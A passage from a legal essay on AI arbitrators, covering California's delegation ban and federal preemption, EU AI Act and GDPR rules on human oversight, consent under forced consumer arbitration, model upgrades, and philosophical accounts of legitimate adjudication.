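The ban probably does not apply to the warehouse case, because the parties come from different countries. FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure* reproduces a provision under which the state's separate title on international commercial arbitration supersedes sections 1280 to 1284.2, which include section 1282.1. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *A Look at California's International Arbitration Future* (2022) gives the same explanation for why California's demanding disclosure rules bind only domestic arbitrators. The builder and the Singapore company could therefore choose a seat in San Francisco without running into the ban,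 though it would apply if the builder's dispute were with an owner from Nevada.

### Does federal law displace the ban?

The FAA preempts, or overrides, state laws that conflict with it. In its analysis of the bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee accepts that states may not interfere with the enforcement of arbitration agreements. It concludes that the bill should survive preemption because the bill guides the use of AI in arbitration and does not affect whether claims can go to arbitration.

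The Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) protects the parties' decision to arbitrate and their choices about how to do so, including the choice of arbitrator and procedure. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban on AI risks preemption unless the Supreme Court itself rules that automation is prohibited. He explained that Supreme Court precedent bars state policies that interfere with the "fundamental attributes of arbitration".

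Evans's exception could have the odd result that federal law defeats a state ban on AI drafting but leaves fully automated arbitration to the states. If he is right that the FAA covers only human arbitrators, the Act does not protect a clause that names a machine, and California is free to ban it. But when a human arbitrator uses AI to draft an award, the FAA does apply, and a state rule against a drafting procedure that both parties chose interferes with their agreement. Evans would rather have Congress decide, with a statute covering informed consent, explainability, bias, accountability and court review.

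California's judges might avoid the conflict by reading the section narrowly. The state Supreme Court did something similar in *Hohenshelt v. Superior Court* (2025), which concerned a law that penalizes businesses for paying arbitration fees late in employee and consumer cases. *CA Supreme Court*, by Newby, Wakefield and colleagues, explains that the court found no preemption but rejected a reading under which a business would lose its right to arbitrate after any late payment. According to Ehrlich (2025), in *Appellate Reports*, the court read the statute as incorporating the general contract principles that sometimes excuse non-performance. A court could likewise decide that an arbitrator does not "delegate" when she follows a drafting procedure that both parties requested and keeps the final decision herself. Federal judges need not be as accommodating, and Newby and colleagues expect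 further litigation over the fee rule in federal court.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act lists as high-risk those systems intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case (Annex III, point 8). The same point covers systems intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

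Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny), and disregard or reverse the output. The article does not expressly require a human to decide every case, but it is hard to reconcile with a clause that bars anyone from reviewing or changing the result. The Act's preamble goes further, stating that final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity. However, that passage is about judges, and a preamble does not create duties by itself.

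Under Article 25, a person who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on its provider's duties. Ortolani warns that this could apply to a tribunal that uses a general-purpose language model to research and apply the law. If the engineer asked a chatbot whether the builder breached the contract, she might take on duties written for a software company, such as maintaining a risk-management system. Regulators may hesitate to apply the rule that broadly. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, so software that puts the site diary in date order should be exempt.

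The Act has no provision that lets the parties opt out. It regulates products, and a buyer's consent does not make a non-compliant product compliant. But its main penalties are fines, and it does not void a decision reached with a non-compliant system, so the company would have to argue that the breach made the award contrary to public policy.

There is some precedent for treating EU legislation as public policy. In *Eco Swiss v. Benetton* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court had to treat the ban on anticompetitive agreements as public policy when a party sought to annul an award. But the award in that case gave effect to an allegedly illegal licensing agreement. An order to pay for a warehouse requires nothing illegal, whatever software produced it. A gap in the provider's paperwork should therefore not be enough to annul the award. A system that no human could override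 would be a more serious breach, and probably the kind Ortolani means by violations that consent cannot cure.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives consent a formal role. It protects individuals, so it would not help the Singapore company, but it could help the builder if he trades under his own name and the provider is based in the EU. Article 22 gives him a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, and an award that costs him $15,000 has legal effects.

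Explicit consent is one of the exceptions to this right. Even then, the organization responsible must let the person obtain human intervention, express his point of view and contest the decision. The builder can therefore agree to an automated decision, but a promise that no human will look at it conflicts with the article that permits his consent. A provider could meet the requirement by offering an appeal to a human, but Fortuna's appeal might not be enough, because the human cannot consider whether the AI system weighed the evidence badly.

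The Court of Justice has interpreted "decision" broadly. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a bank refused to lend to her. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In its 2023 ruling, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have little protection, since the bank could not explain the score and the agency could say it had made no decision.

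An AI-drafted award could raise the same problem. If the engineer draws strongly on the system's proposed figure, the proposal may count as the automated decision even though she signs the award. The comparison with SCHUFA is weaker if arbitrators regularly change the drafts they receive, because in that case a low score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan. A provider that wants to stay outside Article 22 would need evidence that its arbitrators regularly make such changes.

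The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission separately proposed rewording that article as a list of conditions under which organizations may automate decisions. The proposal would also clarify that automation can be necessary for a contract even when a human could have made the decision. It would keep the right to human intervention, so a clause excluding all human review would still conflict with the article.

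### One award in three places

The builder's prospects with the rewritten clause depend heavily on the seat. Three possible seats are San Francisco, Amsterdam and Singapore, which applies the Model Law to international arbitration. At all three, the company can object if the system never processed its expert report or decided an issue that nobody had submitted. A debt for building work is arbitrable at all three. The other objections vary by seat.

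| The company's objection | San Francisco seat | Amsterdam seat | Singapore seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arbitration agreement is invalid | Arguable, if the FAA covers only human arbitrators | Strong, because Dutch law requires natural persons | Arguable, because the Model Law does not define "arbitrator" |
| The tribunal was irregular | Weak, because the parties chose it and the state ban covers only domestic cases | Strong in a Dutch court, weaker abroad | Weak, unless the court finds an implied mandatory rule against machines |
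| A court at the seat has annulled the award | Possible | Likely, if the company applies in time | Uncertain |
| Enforcement would offend public policy | Depends on where the builder tries to collect | Depends on where the builder tries to collect | Depends on where the builder tries to collect |

Amsterdam is the worst seat for the builder. The company can ask a Dutch court to annul the award, and the clause will not prevent annulment. A court in Singapore, where the company keeps its money, will then probably refuse enforcement. If the company misses the deadline for annulment, the builder's position improves, because Article V(1)(d) gives the parties' agreement priority over Dutch law. But the company can still argue that the agreement was invalid under Dutch law.

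In San Francisco, the builder avoids both a rule that arbitrators must be natural persons and the new ban. California's international arbitration act follows the Model Law, and the state brought it closer to that text in 2024, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *AB 1903*. The main obstacle is federal law, because the company would argue that a decision without a human arbitrator is not an award under the FAA, and an American court might well agree. Singapore is a better choice because no written rule there clearly bars such a decision, but the builder would be asking its courts to settle a new question.

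The analysis would change again if the company's assets were in another country. Suppose the seat is Singapore and the only assets are in Rotterdam. The Dutch rule that arbitrators must be natural persons governs arbitrations with a Dutch seat, so it would not apply directly. To resist enforcement, the company would have to show that an award made by a machine violates Dutch public policy. After December 2027, it could also invoke the AI Act, which covers providers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. It is unclear whether collecting on an award counts as using the output.

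The ranking also changes if the engineer reviews and signs a draft that the AI system wrote. Amsterdam becomes much safer because she meets the Dutch requirement that an arbitrator be a natural person, although a court could still annul the award if she never decided the case herself. For a dispute between the builder and an owner from Nevada, San Francisco becomes the risky choice, because section 1282.1 prohibits a human arbitrator from handing part of her decision to an AI system, even when both parties have asked her to.

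## When is consent to an AI decision-maker informed and free?

The more clearly both sides chose an AI decision-maker, the harder it is for either to object later. Suppose the floor has already cracked when the builder and the Singapore company discuss how to settle the $90,000 bill. Their lawyers compare an AI system with the engineer, read the provider's test results and agree to use the system for this one dispute. Each side knew what it stood to lose, and either could have refused and kept the arbitration it already had.

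Suppose a woman took out a phone plan in 2023 and ticked a box to accept terms that send all disputes to arbitration under a provider's rules. In 2026 she finds that the phone company has overcharged her by $600, and learns that an AI system will decide her claim. She agreed to arbitrate, but she could not have foreseen this dispute, and the system did not exist when she signed. The company also would not have changed its terms for her.

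*Forced Robot Arbitration* (Horton, 2024) cites surveys that found arbitration clauses in consumer contracts at 81% of Fortune 100 companies and estimated that such clauses covered 60 million American workers. A worker who objects may lose the job offer. Horton told Marketplace that most people enter these agreements without realizing it (*Arbitration agreements are hiding in those terms and conditions you don't read*, 2024).

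That same week, Disney dropped its argument that a man whose wife died at Disney World could not sue. Disney had based the argument partly on terms he accepted when he tried its streaming service. Horton's *Accidental Arbitration* (2025) describes other companies that invoke clauses from contracts unrelated to the lawsuit. A fuller description of the arbitrator would not have helped the man, because he had no reason to connect a streaming subscription with his wife's death.

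Some businesses are in much the same position as the phone customer. Smaller companies and people without lawyers account for nearly 40% of the American Arbitration Association's commercial and construction cases, according to its *Faster. Better. Smarter*. A subcontractor who needs the work may sign whatever form the main contractor sends.

### How companies could impose an AI arbitrator

Horton expects AI to decide cases in what he calls forced arbitration before it does so in American courts. The US Constitution requires judges to take an oath and receive a salary, and due process may require them to explain their decisions. These rules don't apply to arbitrators, because courts don't treat private arbitration as an act of the state. Courts also let parties design their own procedures, and the federal judge Richard Posner wrote that parties could agree to any procedure short of trial by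 battle or, "more doubtfully, by a panel of three monkeys".

In Horton's scenario, an arbitration provider licenses a decision-making system and writes rules for it. A company then either names the system in its contracts or, without needing a new signature, relies on a clause that already adopts the provider's rules. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Using AAA's Rules to Defeat Arbitration Requirements*, the AAA's consumer rules apply whenever a contract names the AAA. If the AAA added an AI procedure to those rules, companies could argue that it covered people who had signed years earlier.

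The AAA still requires both sides to opt in to its AI arbitrator. But Bloomberg Government reported in February 2026 that the AAA expected the tool to be used eventually in consumer and employment disputes.

Companies have a strong financial reason to want AI arbitrators. Horton's *Forced Arbitration in the Fortune 500*, a later study of 582 clauses, reports that lawyers discovered around 2020 that they could gain leverage by filing large numbers of individual claims at once. Companies usually pay most of the arbitration fees, and in one such case the provider JAMS demanded $18 million to handle about 12,500 drivers' claims against Uber. Amazon dropped its consumer arbitration clause after facing more than 75,000 demands. An AI system could decide thousands of claims without a human arbitrator's fee for each one.

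Horton thought AI was ready only for simple, repetitive disputes, such as debt collection and whether a company had wrongly classed its workers as contractors. One program he describes used the answers to 21 questions about a worker to correctly predict over 90% of Canadian tax rulings on that issue. He thought AI was decades away from replacing generalist judges, but within two years GPT-5 was outscoring judges at applying settled law. Companies could now automate many more kinds of dispute than he expected.

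### Which doctrines could stop them?

Horton's main answer is that arbitration under the FAA means a decision by a person. If he is right, the phone company cannot use the Act to make its customer take a dispute to an AI system, though a state could still allow it. About twenty states have adopted a uniform law that defines an arbitrator as "an individual", so he accepts that his reading might at first amount to a nationwide ban.

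The Ninth Circuit has since accepted a similar argument about a different new procedure. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), it refused to send ticket buyers to arbitration with New Era ADR, a new provider with unusual rules for handling claims in bulk. One of its reasons was that the FAA did not protect that kind of procedure.

But a company can probably keep the FAA's protection by having a human sign the award. Horton would let arbitrators use AI as long as they do not treat its output as conclusive, and the phone customer cannot see how her arbitrator treated it. He also accepts that "person" included corporations in 1925, so a provider might name itself as the arbitrator and run the software. The definition is therefore a strong defense against awards made by AI but a weak one against awards drafted by AI, which are what the AAA offers.

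The doctrine of unconscionability could apply to both. It lets a court refuse to enforce a term that one side imposed and that is unfairly one-sided. The Supreme Court weakened the doctrine in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), which held that the FAA overrides state rules that interfere with arbitration's fundamental attributes. Those attributes include speed, low cost and the choice of decision-maker, and the phone company would argue that an AI clause serves all of them.

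Horton warns that a court might agree, but he calls the broadest reading of *Concepcion* an extreme minority view. Judges still strike down clauses that let one side pick the arbitrator. A federal court also rejected a Verizon rule that limited a law firm to ten related cases at a time, because the rule would have kept the claims of 2,712 customers pending for more than 150 years.

The phone customer would have difficulty proving the system unfair, because a system that applies the same rules to both sides does not look one-sided. She would need evidence that it favors companies or makes more mistakes in claims like hers, and the provider holds that evidence. An unconscionability argument should work well against a system the phone company controls, but much less well against one run by an outside provider that does not publish results.

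A person who believes it was unfair to make her use an AI arbitrator may not get to argue that to a judge. Many arbitration clauses contain a delegation provision, which lets the arbitrator decide whether the case belongs in arbitration. The AI system could then rule on her objection to using it. To avoid this, she would have to challenge the delegation provision itself or show that the Federal Arbitration Act does not cover the contract. In *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a judge must decide whether one of the Act's exclusions applies before enforcing such a provision.

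Consumer lawyers also challenge whether the customer agreed at all. Rouzer (2026), in *Eight Powerful New Consumer Strategies Against Forced Arbitration*, lists attacks on digital consent among the newer tactics. These can succeed when a website hides its terms behind a faint link. The company can fix that with a clearer screen, but the customer would then know about the clause and still have no say in it.

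### Is a cheap AI decision better than no hearing?

For many people with small claims, the realistic alternative to an AI decision is no decision. Horton quotes the legal scholar Judith Resnik's finding that "almost no consumers or employees 'do' arbitration at all". He also cites a survey in which 1,256 lawyers who represent employees reported accepting 19% of potential clients who were free to sue, but only 11% of those who had to arbitrate. A procedure that took minutes and needed no lawyer might let the phone customer pursue her $600.

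She would also be giving up less than it seems. Since May 2025, the AAA has decided consumer cases worth $25,000 or less on documents alone unless the arbitrator thinks a hearing is necessary, according to Class Defense Blog's *American Arbitration Association Announces New Consumer and Employment Arbitration Rules* (2025). Before that, either side could insist on a hearing. She would be comparing an AI system with a stranger who may not read her papers carefully.

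This is a good argument for building such systems, but the savings may not reach her. The AAA's AI procedure costs $2,500 per claim, more than four times what she is owed, so it would help her only if the price fell or the company paid. Automation would also remove the pressure that arbitrators' fees put on companies to settle large groups of claims.

Cheaper formats can have other drawbacks. An earlier study by Horton found that plaintiffs were less likely to win in forced remote arbitration (reported in Public Citizen, *Horton article finds plaintiffs less likely to win in forced remote arbitration*). Companies that arbitrate frequently already tend to win more, and they would learn how an AI system tends to decide faster than a customer who uses it once. The American Arbitration Association advertises its simulator as a way to "prepare a winning strategy" before filing.

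Even if AI decisions are good for consumers, companies do not need to impose them. A clause could bind only the phone company, requiring it to accept an AI decision if the customer asked for one after the dispute arose. The customer would get the cheap procedure, and the company could not stall by withholding its agreement. A company that says AI arbitration benefits its customers should be willing to offer such a clause. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service already works in a similar way, since its final decisions bind a bank only if the customer accepts them.

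### How EU law treats the same clause

The phone customer would be much better protected in the European Union. Under a 2013 directive on consumer dispute resolution, an agreement to use a dispute resolution body does not bind a consumer if she made it before the dispute arose and it takes away her right to go to court.

A 1993 directive covers unfair contract terms in general. Under it, a term that the parties did not negotiate individually does not bind the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to her detriment. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes some arbitration clauses, as well as terms the consumer had no real opportunity to read before signing.

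The EU's Court of Justice applied the 1993 directive to a phone contract in *Mostaza Claro* (2006). A Spanish customer had taken part in an arbitration, lost, and then asked a court to annul the award. The Court of Justice held that the national court had to consider whether the arbitration clause was unfair, and annul the award if it was, even though she had not objected to the clause during the arbitration.

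An American court must enforce the clause unless the customer shows a reason not to. A European court must itself check whether the clause is unfair, and it makes little difference whether a human signed the AI system's draft. These directives do not protect employees, who depend on national labor law. They also do not provide an inexpensive hearing, so a European customer may keep her right to sue and still give up on recovering her $600.

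### What would an informed party need to know?

Two companies can choose freely and still choose badly if they know little about the system. Before using the AI arbitrator, a party must accept the terms in the American Arbitration Association's *Digital Dispute Resolution Center* (2025), which include warnings that the AI's output may be "incorrect, incomplete, outdated, or biased" and that the AAA does not monitor it in real time. The table compares these terms and the procedural rules with what a party would need to give informed consent.

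| What a party needs to know | Why it matters | What the AAA's terms and rules say |
|---|---|---|
| Which system and version will be used | Two versions may decide the same case differently | They mention foundation models (the general-purpose models underneath) but name none |
| Who trained it, and on what | It may have learned from a different kind of dispute | Nothing, though the AAA has announced elsewhere that it used more than 1,500 construction awards |
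| How often it is wrong | Without a rate, nobody can compare it with a human | A warning about errors, but no figures |
| Who reviews its work | The reviewer may be the only person who can catch a mistake | A trained human arbitrator, who can change or disregard the draft |
| What appeal exists | A wrong award may be final | Correction of clerical and calculation errors only |

The error rate is the most important missing information. In *International Arbitration* (2026), a briefing for companies, the law firm Akin Gump promises an update once there is more reliable data on the perceived quality of awards. Bates and Torres-Fowler suggest that companies with many similar disputes may run pilots and track award quality and later challenges themselves. A builder with a single dispute over a cracked floor cannot do that, so he depends on what the provider publishes.

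A single accuracy figure could also mislead. Suppose a system decides 95% of all cases correctly, but only 80% when the customer has no lawyer. The phone company could truthfully advertise 95% while its customer, who has no lawyer, faced a one-in-five chance of a wrong decision. A useful disclosure would give the accuracy rate for disputes like hers, show which side the mistakes favored, and include the rate for human arbitrators on the same cases.

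Very little of this disclosure would help a consumer when she signs up. Someone choosing a phone plan has no use for an error rate in billing disputes, and would have to guess which kind of dispute she might have. She has a reason to read the disclosure once the company has overcharged her. Better disclosure therefore does little for consumers unless they can still refuse the AI decision-maker after a dispute arises.

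### What if the model changes after the parties agree?

Parties may agree to one system and get another, because the American Arbitration Association (AAA) applies the version of its AI rules in force on the day of filing. In November 2025, the AAA asked parties to consent to a human "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the AI's preliminary decision. By February 2026, it had added "revising as needed", so anyone who agreed in December and filed in March got the new wording.

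That change helps the parties because it spells out the reviewer's power to alter the decision, but a later change might not help them. The AAA can also amend the rule that lets the respondent reject the AI arbitrator and go to ordinary arbitration, although a court might not let it impose AI on someone who had agreed only to AAA arbitration.

The software also changes. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says Release 1.6 updated the AI-assisted review in July 2026. The terms of use also let the AAA fine-tune its own version of the model with users' feedback and aggregated data. New terms take effect when the AAA posts them, and anyone who keeps using the platform accepts them.

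Providers can reply that arbitration has always worked like this. A clause that names an institution's rules usually means the rules in force when the case starts, including amendments made since the contract was signed. That is sensible for deadlines and filing methods, which parties rarely care about when they sign, but more doubtful when an amendment affects who decides the case.

In *AQZ v ARA* (2015), Singapore's High Court upheld an award by one arbitrator even though the contract called for three, because newer expedited rules allowed it. Two years later, in the *Noble Resources* case, a Shanghai court refused to enforce a different Singapore award after the arbitral institution had also appointed one arbitrator instead of three.

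Changing the model is closer to replacing an arbitrator who has died. A court can appoint a substitute with the same powers, but the parties know the first arbitrator is gone and can find out who the new one is. The AAA's AI rules also let the parties object to a replacement human arbitrator, but include no procedure for objecting to a replacement model.

American courts have already had to decide how much a named decision-maker matters. The National Arbitration Forum handled 214,000 debt collection cases in 2006, Horton reports, but it stopped taking consumer cases in 2009 after regulators found that it had extensive ties to the collection industry. Many contracts still named it, and some courts appointed a substitute, while others held that the Forum was so central to the agreement that the whole arbitration clause failed. Parties who name an AI system will probably face the same uncertainty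 when its developer retires it.

A change to the system should require fresh consent if it could affect the result. Replacing the foundation model is like replacing the arbitrator, since the new model may weigh the same evidence differently, as the two versions of Claude did over the disputed charge. Repairing an upload button should not require fresh consent, because it is like amending a filing rule. Fine-tuning is harder to classify, but the provider can test it by running the old and new versions on the same past cases and counting the outcomes that differ.

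Keeping the original version of the AI system is a poor solution for long contracts. Developers withdraw old models, and in 2031 neither the builder nor the company may want a system from 2026 when better ones exist. Both need notice of an upgrade and a chance to object. However, a company that owes $90,000 could object to every upgrade to delay payment, so an objection should send the case straight to a human arbitrator the parties have already chosen.

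### What a sound clause would say

For the builder and the company, who both have lawyers and can bind themselves before any dispute, the clause would need to state:

1. **Which disputes it covers.** The system handles claims for money under this contract, up to $90,000, that documents can settle. Anything that depends on a witness's honesty goes to the engineer.
2. **Who decides.** Either the system proposes an award and the engineer decides, or the system decides and nobody reviews the merits. The clause says which, because "using AI" could mean either.
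3. **Which system.** It gives the provider, the underlying model and the version.
4. **What both sides have seen.** The provider has disclosed the training data in general terms, error rates on comparable construction disputes, how often reviewers change drafts, and its dealings with each party.
5. **What happens when the system changes.** The provider tells both sides and reports how often the new version reaches a different result on an agreed set of test cases. Above an agreed limit, either side has ten days to object.
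6. **Who takes over.** If someone objects, the provider closes or a court rejects the system, the engineer decides the case alone. The rest of the clause survives.
7. **How to challenge the result.** A second human arbitrator hears appeals on stated grounds, by a stated deadline and at a stated cost. The parties keep their right to go to court on the grounds the law provides.

The fifth item would take the most negotiation. If the limit is 5%, a new version that differs in three cases out of 100 automatically replaces the old one, even if all three concern cracked floors. The builder might therefore ask for a lower limit in disputes about defects. He should also check that the provider can keep the old version running until a pending case ends, since after a change halfway through, the new version would judge arguments that the parties wrote for the old one.

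The phone customer could not negotiate any of this, and few people would read it in the terms of a phone plan. Her clause can be much shorter if it lets her choose after a dispute arises: "If we have a dispute, you can choose an AI decision, a human arbitrator or a court, and we will accept your choice." The company would give her the details about the system when she makes her claim, and set a deadline that leaves her enough time to read them.

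## Does consent make an AI decision legitimate, or only legally valid?

An AI decision is legally valid if a court will enforce it. It is legitimate if the losing party has good reason to accept it, whether or not a court would require them to. In a dispute between two companies, free and informed consent does much to make the decision legitimate because it gives the loser a reason to pay. But consent doesn't give the loser a reason to believe the decision was right, and it doesn't bind anyone outside the contract.

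A decision can be legitimate without being legally valid. If the builder and the company choose an AI system and a seat in Amsterdam, a Dutch court can annul the result, but if the company made that choice with its lawyers and then lost, it still has good reason to pay. Conversely, a court might enforce an award against the phone customer, although the box she ticked gives her little reason to accept it. It is harder to say what consent achieves when it is real, as it is between the builder and the company.

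### What does a coin toss prove?

Suppose the builder and the company agree to toss a coin for the $90,000, and the builder loses. He can't complain that the toss had nothing to do with the concrete, because he knew that when he agreed, and he would have taken the money if he had won. If consent can bind him to a method that is right only by luck, it should also bind him to an AI system that reads the file and is usually right.

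People who agree to a coin toss have to honor the result, even though no human decides it and nobody gives reasons for it. A promise to accept a result can therefore bind people without a human decision-maker or an explanation. Anyone who thinks an AI decision could never morally bind the parties has to explain why a coin toss can.

But nobody takes a coin toss as showing who was right. The builder who loses the toss is out $90,000, but nobody has found that he poured a bad floor. An award against him may contain that finding, and his insurer or his next client may believe it. A system that is supposed to judge the case can also get it wrong, which can't happen with a fair coin toss because it doesn't involve judging the case.

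Being right more often than a coin flip isn't enough to make a decision system legitimate. Suppose builders are at fault for 80% of cracked warehouse floors, and a system always rules against the builder without opening the file. It would be right 80% of the time, but the builder would have more reason to resent it than a coin flip, which would at least give him a chance of winning.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, illustrates what is missing with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner is out and believes the screen is blue because of those odds, while a friend believes it because she sees the screen. If the screen was actually another color, the owner was just unlucky, but the friend's mistake would need an explanation, perhaps poor eyesight, because only her belief depended on what the screen showed. Huq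 adds that decisions based on evidence like the owner's don't deter anyone. For example, a builder who will lose the case regardless of what the site diary shows has no reason to pour the floor carefully.

The parties to a building contract could agree in advance that the builder will pay 80% of the cost of any floor repair. That term would set a price without judging his work. If they agree instead that an AI system will decide who was at fault, they have consented to a decision based on the evidence, and their consent doesn't cover a decision made without considering it.

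### Why defer to a better judge?

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for legitimate authority. Normally, one person has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons he already has by following the first person's directions than by working out for himself what those reasons require. Raz's example is an arbitrator, who is supposed to weigh the reasons that already apply to the parties. Her decision then replaces those reasons as their guide to what to do.

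The builder and the company already have a reason to settle the bill for whatever sum the contract requires. Neither is good at working out that sum, since the builder says $90,000 and the company says nothing is due. Suppose that in disputes like theirs the engineer gets close to the right figure in 80 cases out of 100, and an AI system in 90. On Raz's test, they should defer to the engineer's decision, and they have even more reason to defer to the system's. The company should also pay without reopening the evidence, because if it complied only when it agreed with the result, it would be relying on its own judgment again.

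Raz's account allows for mistakes and distinguishes large ones from clear ones. In his example, someone adds up about thirty numbers. If exactly one has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. Another total could be off by thousands and look fine until someone repeats the sum. Raz left open whether a clear mistake cancels the duty to obey, but people can at least spot one without redoing the authority's work. The company could reasonably accept the risk that the system misjudges the repair cost and still refuse to pay for a warehouse that nobody built.

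Authority of this kind also varies with the subject and the person. A system that is good at checking invoices may be poor at explaining cracks in concrete, and a company that specializes in concrete has less reason to defer to it than one with no experience of the material. If the provider doesn't publish error rates, the parties may be unable to tell whether the system passes the test.

Raz's test does not require consent, which is a problem if passing it is supposed to be enough for legitimate authority. An accurate enough system would seem to have authority over the phone customer even if she had refused to let it decide. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that knowing better doesn't entitle anyone to give orders. A financial adviser may know how much her client should save for retirement, but the client doesn't owe it to her to save that much.

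Consent can supply the missing entitlement. The builder and the company owe it to each other to follow the system's decision because they promised to, and the system's accuracy gives them reason to think the sum is roughly what the contract required. If they had agreed to a coin toss instead, they would have no such reason to trust the result, even though they had promised to follow it. When the phone company imposes an accurate system on a customer, the customer has reason to trust the sum but never promised to accept it.

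### Should people judge the decider by its output?

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argued that people should evaluate an AI judge by its opinions, not by how it produces them. This was a thought experiment, but language models can now write the kind of opinion he imagined, so his proposal has become practical.

He calls his test the Modified John Henry Test, after the railroad worker in a folk song who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human judges each write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them and decides which are persuasive. If the program does at least as well as the average human, it is good enough to decide cases. It needn't match the best judges, because most litigants don't get them.

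Volokh chose persuasion as the standard because experts disagree about which results are correct. A panelist persuaded by an opinion believes its result is right, so it would be odd for her to call the program a bad judge. He similarly argues that people who want wise or compassionate judges can ask the panel which decisions are wisest, and that if the program wins, its lack of feelings shouldn't matter.

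Persuasion is a risky standard for a language model, though. Coan and Surden (2025) warn that a model's straightforward, convincing text can hide value choices and policy decisions. One of Volokh's designs would make this worse, because the program writes an opinion for every plausible outcome and picks the one most likely to persuade. That favors whichever result is easiest to defend in writing. Volokh replies that retired judges have decades of practice resisting manipulation. But in court they also had an opposing lawyer who could point out what a brief left out. The test would be safer if the panel also saw the case file and the best opinion for the other side.

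For disputes about facts, Volokh proposes a different test that uses cases where the testers already know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence emerged later. This test suits the warehouse dispute much better. The testers could collect old cases in which someone eventually cut into the floor and found the cause of the cracks, then give the program and several engineers only the earlier evidence.

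Volokh saw arbitration as a "test bench" for AI judging, because businesses could volunteer for it long before the public would force it on litigants. He suggested that a consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases and a range of acceptable results, then endorse any program that passed. A customer who lost would then have a better reason to accept the result than the fact that she signed an agreement, because people representing her interests would have helped set the standard.

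### Does law need thoughtfulness?

In *Thoughtfulness and the Rule of Law*, Waldron (2023) argues against equating the rule of law with predictability. He prefers flexibility to rote rule-following, even if it makes the law somewhat vague. In a 2011 lecture with the same title, he said that law can make people more reflective by governing them through standards, such as reasonable care, rather than "the robotic precision of rules". Nappert's argument that an award contains a human element draws on this idea.

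Waldron's complaint is about rigid rules, so it may not apply to an AI arbitrator, since a language model can apply a standard such as "workmanlike" as readily as a numerical limit. His book, however, describes thoughtfulness as the intervention of human intelligence in applying the law (Waldron). If "human" is part of the definition, no machine can qualify, but the definition doesn't explain what a machine that handles standards well would be missing.

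A more practical worry is that the parties may not be able to predict how an AI will apply a vague term. Waldron (2016) observes in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* that value terms work best when people who apply a norm to themselves can expect officials to apply it the same way later. The builder's foreman applies "workmanlike" to himself when he decides whether the morning is too cold to pour concrete. He has a fair idea how an engineer would judge his decision, but may have no idea how a particular AI model would judge it. The provider could test how closely the model's judgments match those of working engineers by comparing their answers.

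Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, takes nearly the opposite view from Waldron. He imagines a new republic in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state-run model called Judge.AI applies them and can give advisory opinions in advance. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who want judges to follow the words of a statute, have to welcome such a system. With a similar service, the foreman could ask at six in the morning whether to pour and get a clear answer. But he would no longer have to think about what good work requires, which is the kind of reflection Waldron wants the law to encourage.

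When two companies agree to use an AI arbitrator, their consent largely answers Waldron's objection. Companies already choose predictability over reflection when they agree in advance on the damages for each day of delay, and they may make the same choice about their arbitrator. A state that required everyone to use Judge.AI would need a different answer to the objection, because it couldn't rely on consent.

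### Can the parties take part by arguing?

Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, stressed that adjudication guarantees the parties a chance to present their proofs and arguments. Like an adjudicator, a livestock judge at an agricultural fair must be impartial, but he may rank the cattle without hearing from the farmers.

Because argument is the parties' only way of taking part, Fuller thought that adjudication bears a "burden of rationality" that contracts and elections don't. If the decision made no pretense of being rational, he wrote, the whole proceeding would become a farce. Deciding by coin toss is not a farce, because the parties don't present arguments first. But it would be a farce to have the builder spend two weeks assembling evidence that could not affect the system's decision.

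An AI system that responds to arguments can meet much of Fuller's demand. The provider can also record which documents the model received, whereas nobody can be sure that a human arbitrator read every page. Responsibility is a bigger difficulty. Fuller remarked that a voter who falls asleep in front of the television doesn't deserve the condemnation due to a judge who sleeps through counsel's arguments. The judge has a duty to listen, but a model that skips a page breaches no duty, so the parties need a person or company to answer for the failure.

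The parties can also agree to skip argument and let the system decide like a livestock judge, from photographs and measurements alone. Consent could make that a fair way to settle a dispute over a bill. But the procedure still wouldn't be adjudication, and a provider that advertised it as a hearing would be misleading its customers.

### Should a judge be someone who could be judged?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a defendant could one day be a defendant, which gives her decision a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule. An AI system does not face that possibility, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

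In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that this objection would hold even if machines became better than people in every utilitarian sense. They argue that being able to imagine oneself in the defendant's place makes mercy easier, and that mercy cannot be automated.

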